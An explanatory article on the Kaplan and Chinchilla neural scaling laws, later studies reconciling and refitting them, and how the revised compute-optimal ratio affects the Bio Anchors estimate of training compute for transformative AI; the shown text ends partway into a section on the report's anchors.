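# How the Chinchilla revision of neural scaling laws changed estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI

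## What did the Chinchilla study change about how language models are trained?

Neural scaling laws are formulas that predict a neural network's performance from its size, the amount of data it learns from and the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers train many small networks, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to networks that nobody has built yet. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) concluded that a developer with more computation available should use most of it to train a larger model. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded that model size and the amount of data should increase together. They worked at the AI company DeepMind and tested their result by training a model called Chinchilla, and people now use that name for the study.

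The change also affected forecasts of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Several of these forecasts start by estimating the computation needed to train such a system. They use a scaling law to convert a target for the system into a number of operations, so revising the law changes the estimate.

### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

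A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model's size, N, is its number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. D is the number of tokens the model trains on. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with the tokens that came next and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error.

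Language models are usually scored by their loss, the average error per token, measured in nats. A loss of L nats means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of e^−L. A model guessing blindly among the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used would score about 10.8 nats. At 2 nats, the typical probability is about 14%. No model can reach zero loss, because text is inherently partly unpredictable. The part that no model could remove is called the irreducible loss, and the rest, which more parameters and data can shrink, is called the reducible loss.

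Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that training takes. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, a simple approximation works well:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of six in an appendix. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter is used in two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. The approximation leaves out the network's attention operation, which typically accounts for less than 10% of the total.

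GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training compute was 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. A machine doing 10^15 operations per second would need about ten years to do that much computation.

Because training compute C is proportional to model size N times the amount of data D, the same compute could have trained a model half the size on twice the data, or one twice the size on half the data, but these models would not have been equally good. The two studies disagree about which division is compute-optimal, meaning that it gives the lowest loss for a fixed C.

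### What a forecast does with these quantities

A compute requirement is a forecaster's estimate of how much training compute would be enough to produce transformative AI (TAI) with the algorithms of a given year. (Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* defines TAI more loosely, as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future".) The forecaster compares this requirement with the compute a developer will be able to afford, which depends on how many operations a dollar buys and how much the developer will spend on one training run. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors. According to Hadshar's post, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, the report models the probability that the required compute will be attainable in a given year.

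If the compute requirement rises tenfold, the forecast date moves later by however long affordable compute takes to grow tenfold. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the scaling law. Someone who starts with a required model size needs the law to work out the number of training tokens before calculating compute as 6ND, while someone who starts with a required loss needs it to find the N and D that reach that loss with the least compute. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* notes that Cotra reserved 10% of her probability for the case in which all her estimates fall well short of the compute required.

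### The Kaplan law and its advice

Kaplan and colleagues trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When a model had all the data and training time it could use, its loss fell as a power of its size:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The loss also followed a power law in data, with an exponent of 0.095, and in efficiently allocated compute, with an exponent of 0.050.

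To find out how to spend a budget, they fitted another formula, for loss as a function of model size and the number of training steps, held compute fixed and solved for the best size. They also read the best sizes directly off their training runs. The two routes agreed to within a few per cent, and the result was

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) suggested that "big models may be more important than big data" because larger models learned more from each token. If so, it was efficient to train a very large model on a modest amount of text and stop long before it had learned everything it could.

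OpenAI acted on the Kaplan analysis within months. Brown and colleagues say they followed it by training much larger models on many fewer tokens than was typical. They compare RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million parameters that processed 2 trillion tokens in training, with a smaller version of GPT-3 that had 2.7 billion parameters and processed 300 billion. The two took about the same amount of compute to train. Other developers then raised the number of parameters while keeping to about 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion and used slightly less data than GPT-3.

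Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to fail eventually. With enough compute, the predicted loss approaches zero, which is impossible for real text. The formulas also contradict each other at large scales. If data grows only as C^0.27, where C is compute, the compute formula eventually predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows. They estimated that this would happen at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days (one of these is 10^15 operations per second for a day), with about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, but warned that the figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3 already used about a third of that compute. A forecast that extends the Kaplan law orders of magnitude past GPT-3 therefore goes well beyond the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected it to fail.

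### Four hundred models and three methods

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate how best to divide compute between model size and training data.

In its first method, the Chinchilla study trained models of fixed sizes four times each, with the longest run sixteen times the length of the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, it identified the run with the lowest loss, then fitted a trend through those runs.

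For the second method, the researchers fixed the compute instead. They chose nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes on each. For each budget, the plot of loss against model size is a U-shaped curve. Models on the left are too small, and those on the right are so large that the budget ran out before they had been trained on enough text. The lowest point of each curve marks the best model size for that budget, and the nine points show how the best size changes with compute.

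The third method was to fit a single formula to the final losses of all these runs. This is the method that later forecasts use, and the next part explains it step by step.

| Method | Parameters grow as | Data grows as | Best size for Gopher's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss across training runs | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 67 billion |
| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 63 billion |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 40 billion |
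| Kaplan law, for comparison | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | |

Under the Kaplan law, ten times the compute means about 5.4 times the parameters (10^0.73) and 1.9 times the data (10^0.27). With both exponents at 0.5, as in the first Chinchilla method, it means about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the data. The gap grows with the budget, so at 100 times the compute, the Kaplan law gives 29 times the parameters and only 3.5 times the data, while Chinchilla gives 10 times both.

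The gap between the Kaplan and Chinchilla estimates of the best model size is easy to miss at small compute budgets, but it grows with compute. For 10^21 FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues calculated an optimum of 4.68 billion parameters under the Kaplan law and 2.86 billion under their own first method. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. Extrapolated to Gopher's budget, some 576 times larger, the two optima are about 480 billion and 67 billion parameters, which differ by a factor of seven, and the budgets in TAI forecasts are far larger than Gopher's. Later work, including *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), examines why the two studies' results differ.

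### The Chinchilla law and the best division of compute

The formula from the third method is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss, the floor that the Kaplan formulas lack. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for having trained it on finite data. Each penalty shrinks as its own quantity grows and pays no attention to the other, so a huge model with little data stays stuck on the third term however huge it gets.

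Gopher, for example, has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.99 nats, of which 0.052 comes from the model's limited size and 0.251 from its limited training data. The shortage of data therefore accounts for about five sixths of the reducible loss.

The best division follows from a little calculus. Fix the budget C, so that D = C/(6N), and put this into the formula:

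L(N) = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

Now only N is free. Making the model larger reduces the second term and increases the third, since every extra parameter costs tokens. At the minimum the two effects cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying through by N gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

In words: at the optimum, one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one per cent more data. Solving for N and D gives

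N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The exponents depend only on α and β, and both would be exactly one half if α and β were equal. The fitted values are close enough that both exponents are near one half, at 0.28/0.62 = 0.45 for parameters and 0.34/0.62 = 0.55 for data. Hoffmann and colleagues report 0.46 and 0.54, presumably because they used constants with more digits than they printed.

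For Gopher, the two sides of the balance are 0.018 for parameters and 0.070 for data, so one per cent more data would have reduced the loss about four times as much as one per cent more parameters.

The study is usually summarized as recommending 20 training tokens per parameter, which matches its first two methods and the model DeepMind went on to train. The Kaplan law gives no fixed ratio, since tokens per parameter fall by almost a factor of three with each tenfold increase in compute. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, Gopher on about 1.1, and Megatron-Turing NLG on about 0.5.

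### Chinchilla against Gopher

These results came from models of at most about 16 billion parameters, so Hoffmann and colleagues tested them at full scale. They trained Chinchilla with roughly the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times as many tokens (1.4 trillion). The 6ND approximation gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, a difference small enough to ignore for most purposes.

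Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost all the tests. On MMLU, which has exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% (GPT-3 had scored 43.9%). It did better than Gopher in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. A panel of competitive forecasters had predicted that the best MMLU score would be 63.4% in June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early without using more training compute than Gopher. Because Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, it is also much cheaper to run.

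The two models differed in more than size and amount of training text. Chinchilla also used a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), which improves performance by itself, as smaller experiments in the same paper show. The researchers also caution that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen the test material, so they put more weight on MMLU than on plain text prediction. Neither point looks big enough to explain the result, since the larger model lost despite being four times the size.

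A bigger limitation is that the comparison involves just two large runs. It is strong evidence that 20 tokens per parameter is better than one, but it doesn't show whether 20 is better than 50. The third method's fitted formula put the best size for Chinchilla's budget at 40 billion parameters, which would mean Chinchilla was still too large, but nobody trained a model of that size to check.

The finding is also about efficiency, so a developer with enough money can ignore it. In the conference version of the paper, Hoffmann and colleagues mention PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and outperformed Chinchilla despite being trained on only 768 billion tokens. PaLM used about five times as much compute.

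### Data and compute for larger models

The study ends up with a price list. For a model of a given size, Hoffmann and colleagues calculated how many tokens and how much compute would make that size the optimal one. These rows come from their first method:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 3.85 × 10^24 | 6.7 |
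| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 1.27 × 10^26 | 221 |
| 10 trillion | 216.2 trillion | 1.30 × 10^28 | 22,516 |

The model in the first row is the size of GPT-3, and it needs about twelve times the data and compute that were used to train GPT-3. (The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for this model, 4.2 trillion tokens and 4.41 × 10^24 FLOP.) Further down, a model ten times larger needs about a hundred times as much compute, since the data has to grow tenfold too. Under the Kaplan law, the same tenfold increase in size would multiply the compute by only about 23.

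The lower rows of the table are extrapolations. The largest of the nine fixed budgets was 3 × 10^21 FLOP and Chinchilla itself took about 6 × 10^23, so the last row is more than 20,000 times beyond anything in the study. The choice of method also starts to matter at this scale. For a trillion parameters, the fitted formula gives 94.1 trillion tokens and 5.65 × 10^26 FLOP, over four times the compute in the table. For ten trillion parameters it gives 8.55 × 10^28 FLOP, more than six times as much. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the estimates from their methods as similar, which is fair for planning the next training run, but forecasters who estimate training compute from model size would get answers that differ by most of an order of magnitude.

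## Why did the two studies disagree, and has the new ratio held up?

In the Kaplan law the best model size grows as C^0.73, and in the Chinchilla law as C^0.50. If the difference came from the training text or the type of network, either exponent might apply to some future system, but if one team made a mistake, forecasters can discard its exponent. Research since 2024 points to mistakes in the Kaplan study, and has also found one in the Chinchilla study, in the one method that forecasts rely on.

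### Learning-rate schedules

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it over a short warmup and then lower it gradually, and a model reaches its best loss only after the rate has come down. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that Kaplan and colleagues had used a single long schedule and taken the losses for shorter runs from partway through it, when the rate was still high. Those losses were worse than the same models would have reached with schedules matched to the shorter runs. The error is largest at small budgets, where the best runs are short, and it makes training a smaller model for longer look better than it should. The estimated best model size is therefore too low at small budgets and grows too fast as budgets increase.

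This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it for two years. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Chinchilla study showed only that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, not that it changes the best division of compute. Two teams tested the explanation in 2024, and both found that the schedule makes little difference to the exponent.

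### Parameters that the Kaplan study left out

Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues leaving the embedding layer out of both the parameter count and the compute. The embedding layer is a table with a list of numbers for every token in a language model's vocabulary. Leaving it out hardly matters for a large model, but it makes up nearly all of a very small one.

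Pearce and Song compared the two counts across the Chinchilla models and found that a simple formula links them. If M is the number of parameters without embeddings, then

N = M + 47,491 × M^(1/3)

The smallest Kaplan model had 768 parameters by the study's own count, but this formula gives a total of about 436,000. Embedding and non-embedding parameters are equal in number when M is around 10 million. When M is 1.5 billion, the top of the Kaplan range, embeddings make up less than 4% of the model.

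In the Chinchilla formula, the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)). For very small models, N grows only as the cube root of M, so the penalty for limited size, A/N^α, shrinks as M^(−α/3). Replacing α with α/3 raises the exponent from β/(α+β) to β/(α/3 + β), or from 0.51 to 0.76 with α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

The Kaplan models span the range between these two limits, so Pearce and Song simulated that range. They generated training curves from the Chinchilla law for 20 model sizes covering it, excluded embeddings from the parameter count, and fitted a power law. The exponent was 0.74 with the Chinchilla study's own constants and 0.78 with a later set. Both are close to the Kaplan study's exponent, even though the simulation used only that study's range of model sizes and its way of counting parameters.

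They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. The learning-rate schedule changed the exponent far less. A single schedule per model, as in the Kaplan study, gave 0.46, and six schedules of different lengths gave 0.49. If Hoffmann and colleagues had been right about the effect of the schedule, the exponent should have fallen with six schedules instead of rising.

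### Rebuilding the Kaplan experiment

Porian and colleagues rebuilt the Kaplan setup and corrected its problems one at a time. They used over 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text.

They started from 0.88, the exponent from Kaplan and colleagues' raw runs. The published 0.73 came from a later calculation that corrected for batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update to its parameters.

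| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan setup, rebuilt | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Batch size and optimiser settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted compute, so they understated the total by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

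The warmup was a separate problem. It lasted 1.57 billion tokens regardless of model size, and for small models the best training length was about the same or shorter. These models needed extra tokens to finish the warmup, so the best amount of data at small compute budgets appeared larger than it was. Porian and colleagues instead set the warmup to one token per parameter.

Next they tried the explanation from 2022 and gave every run its own decay. The exponent moved only from 0.60 to 0.57.

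The rest of the gap came from the optimiser settings. With a batch of about 524,000 tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps, which is probably too few. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and a smoothing setting separately for each model size. For this step they went back to keeping the learning rate constant throughout each run, and they still got the Chinchilla exponent. For Chinchilla's compute, their fit predicts a best model size within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

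### Where the accounts conflict

Both teams reject the idea that the learning-rate schedule explains why the two studies found different exponents. Learning-rate decay still lowers the loss, and Porian and colleagues found that it helps more as compute grows.

The two teams disagree about how much the counting error explains. Pearce and Song consider it the main cause, when combined with the small size of the models, and accept that other differences between the studies probably played a lesser part. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, it explains a little under half of the gap. The teams differ partly because Pearce and Song were trying to explain the corrected 0.73, while Porian and colleagues were trying to explain the raw 0.88. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the old count and the long warmup, they got 0.72. The count and the warmup therefore together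 account for the gap between 0.50 and 0.73, and Pearce and Song didn't examine warmup. Pearce and Song's trained models also used about a thousand times less compute than those of Porian and colleagues. Porian and colleagues' rebuilt experiment is better evidence about what went wrong in 2020, although Pearce and Song's simulation shows more clearly how the counting error works.

Another suggested explanation was the difference in training text. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek had reported an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the quality of that text. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same collection, and they suspect that DeepSeek's runs used some of the text more than once.

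All of these errors shrink as models grow, so the disagreement matters less for forecasts. The last layer becomes a negligible share of the compute, any fixed warmup becomes short compared with the run, and the optimiser settings matter less. The exponent of 0.73 is therefore a result of running small experiments, and there is no good reason to extend it to compute budgets millions of times larger. Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured that ratio, but they estimate that the effect is small.

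### The error in the third method

The Chinchilla study's fitted formula put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget at 40 billion parameters, well below the estimates from the study's other two methods.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI found out why in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They had no access to the original data, so they recovered 245 of the runs from a chart in the original paper, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. They dropped five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which the formula fits badly, and fitted the formula to the other 240.

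| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for parameters | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the fitting errors over all their runs instead of adding them up. Averaging doesn't change the best fit, but it made the values hundreds of times smaller, small enough to trigger the fitting program's stopping rule before it reached the best constants. One of the study's lead authors confirmed this. The same fault explains why the study gave a far too narrow interval for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs. Their own 80% interval is about 0.05 wide.

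Rounding made the problem worse. The paper prints β as 0.28, but comments in its source file give 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, using the rounded value inflates the data penalty by about 13%.

The refit removes most of the disagreement between the three methods. For Gopher's budget, the new constants give an optimal size of 72 billion parameters, close to Chinchilla's 70 billion. For a trillion-parameter model, they give an optimal training compute of 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 1.27 × 10^26 from the study's first method and 5.65 × 10^26 from its original fitted formula.

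The constants also determine how the best number of tokens per parameter changes with compute. It is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so it rises with compute under the original fit, where α is larger, and falls under the refit, where β is slightly larger. The figures below come from putting each set of constants into the formula for the best division.

| Constants | Tokens per parameter at Gopher's budget | At 10^26 FLOP | At 10^30 FLOP |
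|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 93 | 153 | 372 |
| Original, unrounded | 59 | 93 | 206 |
| Refitted | 18 | 16 | 13 |

The familiar ratio of 20 tokens per parameter did not come from the published formula. If the refit is right, anyone who extrapolated that formula to 10^30 FLOP would have used a ratio more than ten times too high. Besiroglu and colleagues list several papers that relied on the old constants, including an Epoch estimate of the compute needed for AI that could replace human researchers.

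The refit is uncertain. At 10^26 FLOP and above, Besiroglu and colleagues consider anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter consistent with the data. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a separate recovery of points from the Chinchilla paper, which gave an exponent of about 0.50 with an interval 0.045 wide. This second recovery is a useful check on Epoch's work, but it relies on the same training runs.

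### Wrong model sizes and lopsided curves

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the model sizes reported in the Chinchilla paper don't match the architectures it lists. A standard formula for counting parameters gives smaller sizes for all 50 models, by 7% on average and 15% at most. But the refitted law hardly changes whether it uses the reported sizes, sizes from the standard formula, or sizes from another formula that matches most of the reported ones. In all three cases, the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter and falls by only about 0.6 to 1.2 with each tenfold increase in compute.

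Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the model sizes. Multiplying every size by the same number changes the ratio of tokens to parameters but keeps it constant as compute grows. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters makes the ratio vary with compute, because the change is large for a small model and trivial for a large one. Leaving out embedding parameters has a similar effect. They conclude that practitioners can still rely on the Chinchilla advice. That is fair for errors in parameter counts, but all these fits use the 2022 runs and the 2022 formula, so a fault in either would go unnoticed.

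The fixed-budget method, the second of the three, also has a flaw. It fits a parabola to each U-shaped curve of loss against model size, but the real curve is lopsided unless α and β are equal. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, show that the bottom of the parabola therefore misses the true optimum by the same factor at every budget, so the estimated exponent is correct but the ratio is wrong. The errors are larger when the runs at each budget aren't centred on the optimum. Meta used this method to plan Llama 3, its 2024 family of language models. Czech and colleagues recovered Meta's data from a chart and found that the method overestimates the best number of tokens for the largest model by about 60%, compared with a direct fit of the formula.

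With compute fixed, training on 60% more tokens means using a model 1.6 times smaller, so the ratio of tokens to parameters was about 2.6 times too high. This error wasted only 6.5% of the training compute. The U-shaped curve is very flat near its minimum, so the optimum is hard to locate, but missing it does little harm.

### A law in which size and data interact

In the Chinchilla formula the penalties for a small model and for little data simply add up. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, dispute this. Working at Meta, they estimated from neighbouring training runs how the benefit of extra parameters changes with the amount of data. An additive formula implies no change at all, but they found that parameters help more when there is more data to go with them. Their formula has one more constant than the Chinchilla law:

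L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. Videau and colleagues got k = 0.41 on Farseer, a set of 404 runs that another team had released, and k = 0.31 on 134 runs of their own. On their own largest test runs, the average error in predicted loss fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On Farseer's largest test runs, it fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%, although the gains were bigger elsewhere in Farseer.

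Including the outer power changes the optimum only indirectly, by changing the fitted values of the other constants. Extrapolated to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the additive law fitted to Farseer gives an optimum of about 380 tokens per parameter, while the new law gives 20 to 40. Trends that Videau and colleagues drew through the data without assuming either formula also give 20 to 40.

That looks like strong evidence against the additive law, but it rests on a long extrapolation. Videau and colleagues describe 2 × 10^25 FLOP as one order of magnitude beyond the data, yet the main Farseer grid stops at 4.1 × 10^21, almost 5,000 times lower. The separate test runs used at most 25 billion parameters and 453 billion tokens, so even they can't have exceeded 7 × 10^22. Still, most of the 380 doesn't come from the extrapolation. The additive law's ratio grows only as C^0.03 on these data, so it must already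 be near 300 at the top of the main grid.

The direction of the trend isn't settled either. The best ratio falls as compute grows on Farseer, but the new law has it rising on Meta's own runs, and Videau and colleagues say that the direction depends on the data and the architecture. On the original Chinchilla runs, k is 0.77 and the new law predicts about as well as the old one. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) sets both α and β to one third, which makes the best ratio constant, and finds that the best model size grows as C^0.5 on both the Chinchilla and Farseer runs. The falling ratio in the Skaling analysis corresponds to an exponent of about 0.56 to 0.58 on Farseer, so the two analyses disagree about whether the ratio changes on the same runs.

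### Why developers train past the optimum

Compute-optimal training minimises the compute used in training and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a smaller model needs less compute per token. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that developers with many users will usually do better with a smaller model trained for longer.

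Under the refitted law, a model 40% of the optimal size reaches the same loss as the optimal model if it trains on 3.9 times as many tokens. Training it takes 58% more compute, but processing each token after training takes 60% less. The smaller model uses less compute overall once it has processed about 2.9 times as many tokens after training as the optimal model would have trained on, which is about 4 trillion for a model like Chinchilla. Below about 15% of the optimal size, no amount of data would make up the difference.

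Meta trained the small models in the Llama 3 family far past the compute-optimal ratio. The 8-billion-parameter version used roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). If the refitted law holds that far from the optimum, a 34-billion-parameter model could have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute, but it would cost four times as much to run. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 39 tokens per parameter. Czech and colleagues say developers commonly overtrain their small and medium models and often keep the largest one near the optimum.

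High token-to-parameter ratios in released models are therefore not evidence against the Chinchilla law. They would mislead a forecaster who used them to estimate how much training a model of a given size needs, because developers add most of the extra tokens to save money on running the model later.

### What a forecaster can rely on

The exponent is the most dependable result. For ordinary text models, most careful fits since 2022 put it near 0.5, and the Skaling analysis of Farseer puts it no higher than 0.58. Making a model a hundred times larger takes 10,000 times the compute if the exponent is 0.50, about 3,200 times if it is 0.57, and about 550 times if it is Kaplan's 0.73. The remaining disagreement is smaller than the change from Kaplan to Chinchilla.

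Other kinds of model may behave differently. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so "model size" can mean either the total number of parameters or the number used per token. Czech and colleagues cite a published law for one such model in which β is 1.91 times α, which implies an exponent of about 0.66. But that model handles images as well as text, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the mixture-of-experts design.

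The ratio of tokens to parameters is less certain, and it matters most to a forecaster who starts from a required model size. Compute is 6 × N × D, which equals 6 × N² times the ratio, so the range of 4 to 40 tokens per parameter becomes a tenfold range in compute. The ratio matters less to a forecaster who starts from a required loss, because under the refitted law, training at ten times the best ratio takes only 58% more compute to reach that loss.

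A fit also depends on which training runs it includes. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, model size and data increase together, so the results can't separate the penalty for limited model size from the penalty for limited data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) proves this for four families of scaling law, including Kaplan's and Chinchilla's. Such a fit may predict the loss of larger models trained at the same ratio, but it is a poor basis for choosing the best ratio.

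The compute needed to reach a given loss is the least certain quantity. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way to four sets of training runs, one of them Epoch's reconstruction of the Chinchilla data. They then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute budget in each set, the alternatives differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for the same loss. Improved fitting software would narrow that range, since the standard procedure often stops short of the best fit, but wouldn't eliminate it. On simulated data, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75. For the Chinchilla runs, 300 times the largest budget is only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model.

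## What does the new ratio do to the Bio Anchors estimate?

Bio Anchors, published two years before the Chinchilla study, gives most of its weight to estimates that start from a required model size. The Chinchilla revision multiplies most of those estimates by about four to nine if the report's own formula is the baseline. That change is small compared with the range of the report's central estimates, which run from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP.

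### From the brain to a parameter count

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, starts from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. She doesn't expect the neural networks of 2020 to use computation as well as the brain does, so she multiplies this by ten, which gives a central estimate of 10^16 FLOP per subjective second for running a transformative model. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person would process in one second. Epoch AI explains that people read three or four words a second, so for a language model a subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words.

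The next step converts this figure from FLOP per second into a number of parameters. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each pass over an input, and Cotra expects 0.1 to 10 passes per subjective second to be enough. People speak about 2.5 words a second and react to events in about a quarter of a second, so a few passes per second would keep up with them. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running on 10^16 FLOP per second would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters.

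Within that range she settles on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which implies 3 × 10^14 parameters. This is slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3. She leans towards the higher ratios because smaller models need less data, which gives developers a reason to keep the parameter count down.

GPT-3 has a lower ratio than Cotra assumed. It performs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and Cotra equates its 300 billion training tokens with about 100 billion subjective seconds, which makes 6 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. At that ratio, a model that runs on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would have more than five times as many parameters as she assumed. The parameter count that the estimate holds fixed is therefore a loose guess, even before applying any scaling law.

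### From a parameter count to training compute

The report gets from size to training compute with one multiplication:

Training compute = F × H × K × N^0.8

F is the compute used to run the model, in FLOP per subjective second, and N is the number of parameters. K × N^0.8 is the number of data points the model needs. H is the effective horizon length, the subjective time per data point. A language model gets feedback on every token, so its horizon is less than a second, but a model learning to run a company might have to act for months before anyone could tell whether a change had improved it.

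Cotra works through an example that gives the value of K. She estimates what it would take to train a model that picks up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes 3 billion parameters, a running cost of 10^11 FLOP per subjective second (more than a bee's brain, less than a mouse's) and data points an hour long. With K = 1,700, the formula gives 65 billion data points and about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which she prices at $200 million. (The printed equation has 10^11 where the number of parameters belongs, but the answer she states is the one for 3 billion.)

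In this example the model gets about 22 data points per parameter, close to the Chinchilla ratio. But the ratio falls as models grow, because the exponent is below 1. At GPT-3's size the formula gives 9.6 data points per parameter. At 3 × 10^14 parameters it gives 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or 2.2 per parameter.

The horizon length is the largest source of uncertainty. Cotra considers horizons from one subjective second to 32 subjective years possible, and splits the range into three hypotheses that each cover a factor of a thousand. The short horizon has a median of 32 seconds, the medium 8.8 hours and the long about a year. She argues that a long horizon may be needed because a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years. But she also argues that a shorter one could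 be enough, since developers can often find an early signal of long-term success, such as human ratings, or build long plans out of short steps of reasoning.

Multiplying the central values gives about 2 × 10^32, 2 × 10^35 and 2 × 10^38 FLOP for the three horizons. The report's medians are lower, at roughly 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38. Cotra combined whole probability distributions for the inputs, so the medians can differ from these products, but a factor of 20 for the short horizon is a large difference. Epoch AI's summary gives 10^32 for the short horizon and 10^37 for the long one, so the starting figures are uncertain by a factor of ten, which complicates any comparison with a new scaling law.

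### The weight on the scaling law

Only some of the six anchors depend on how data grows with model size.

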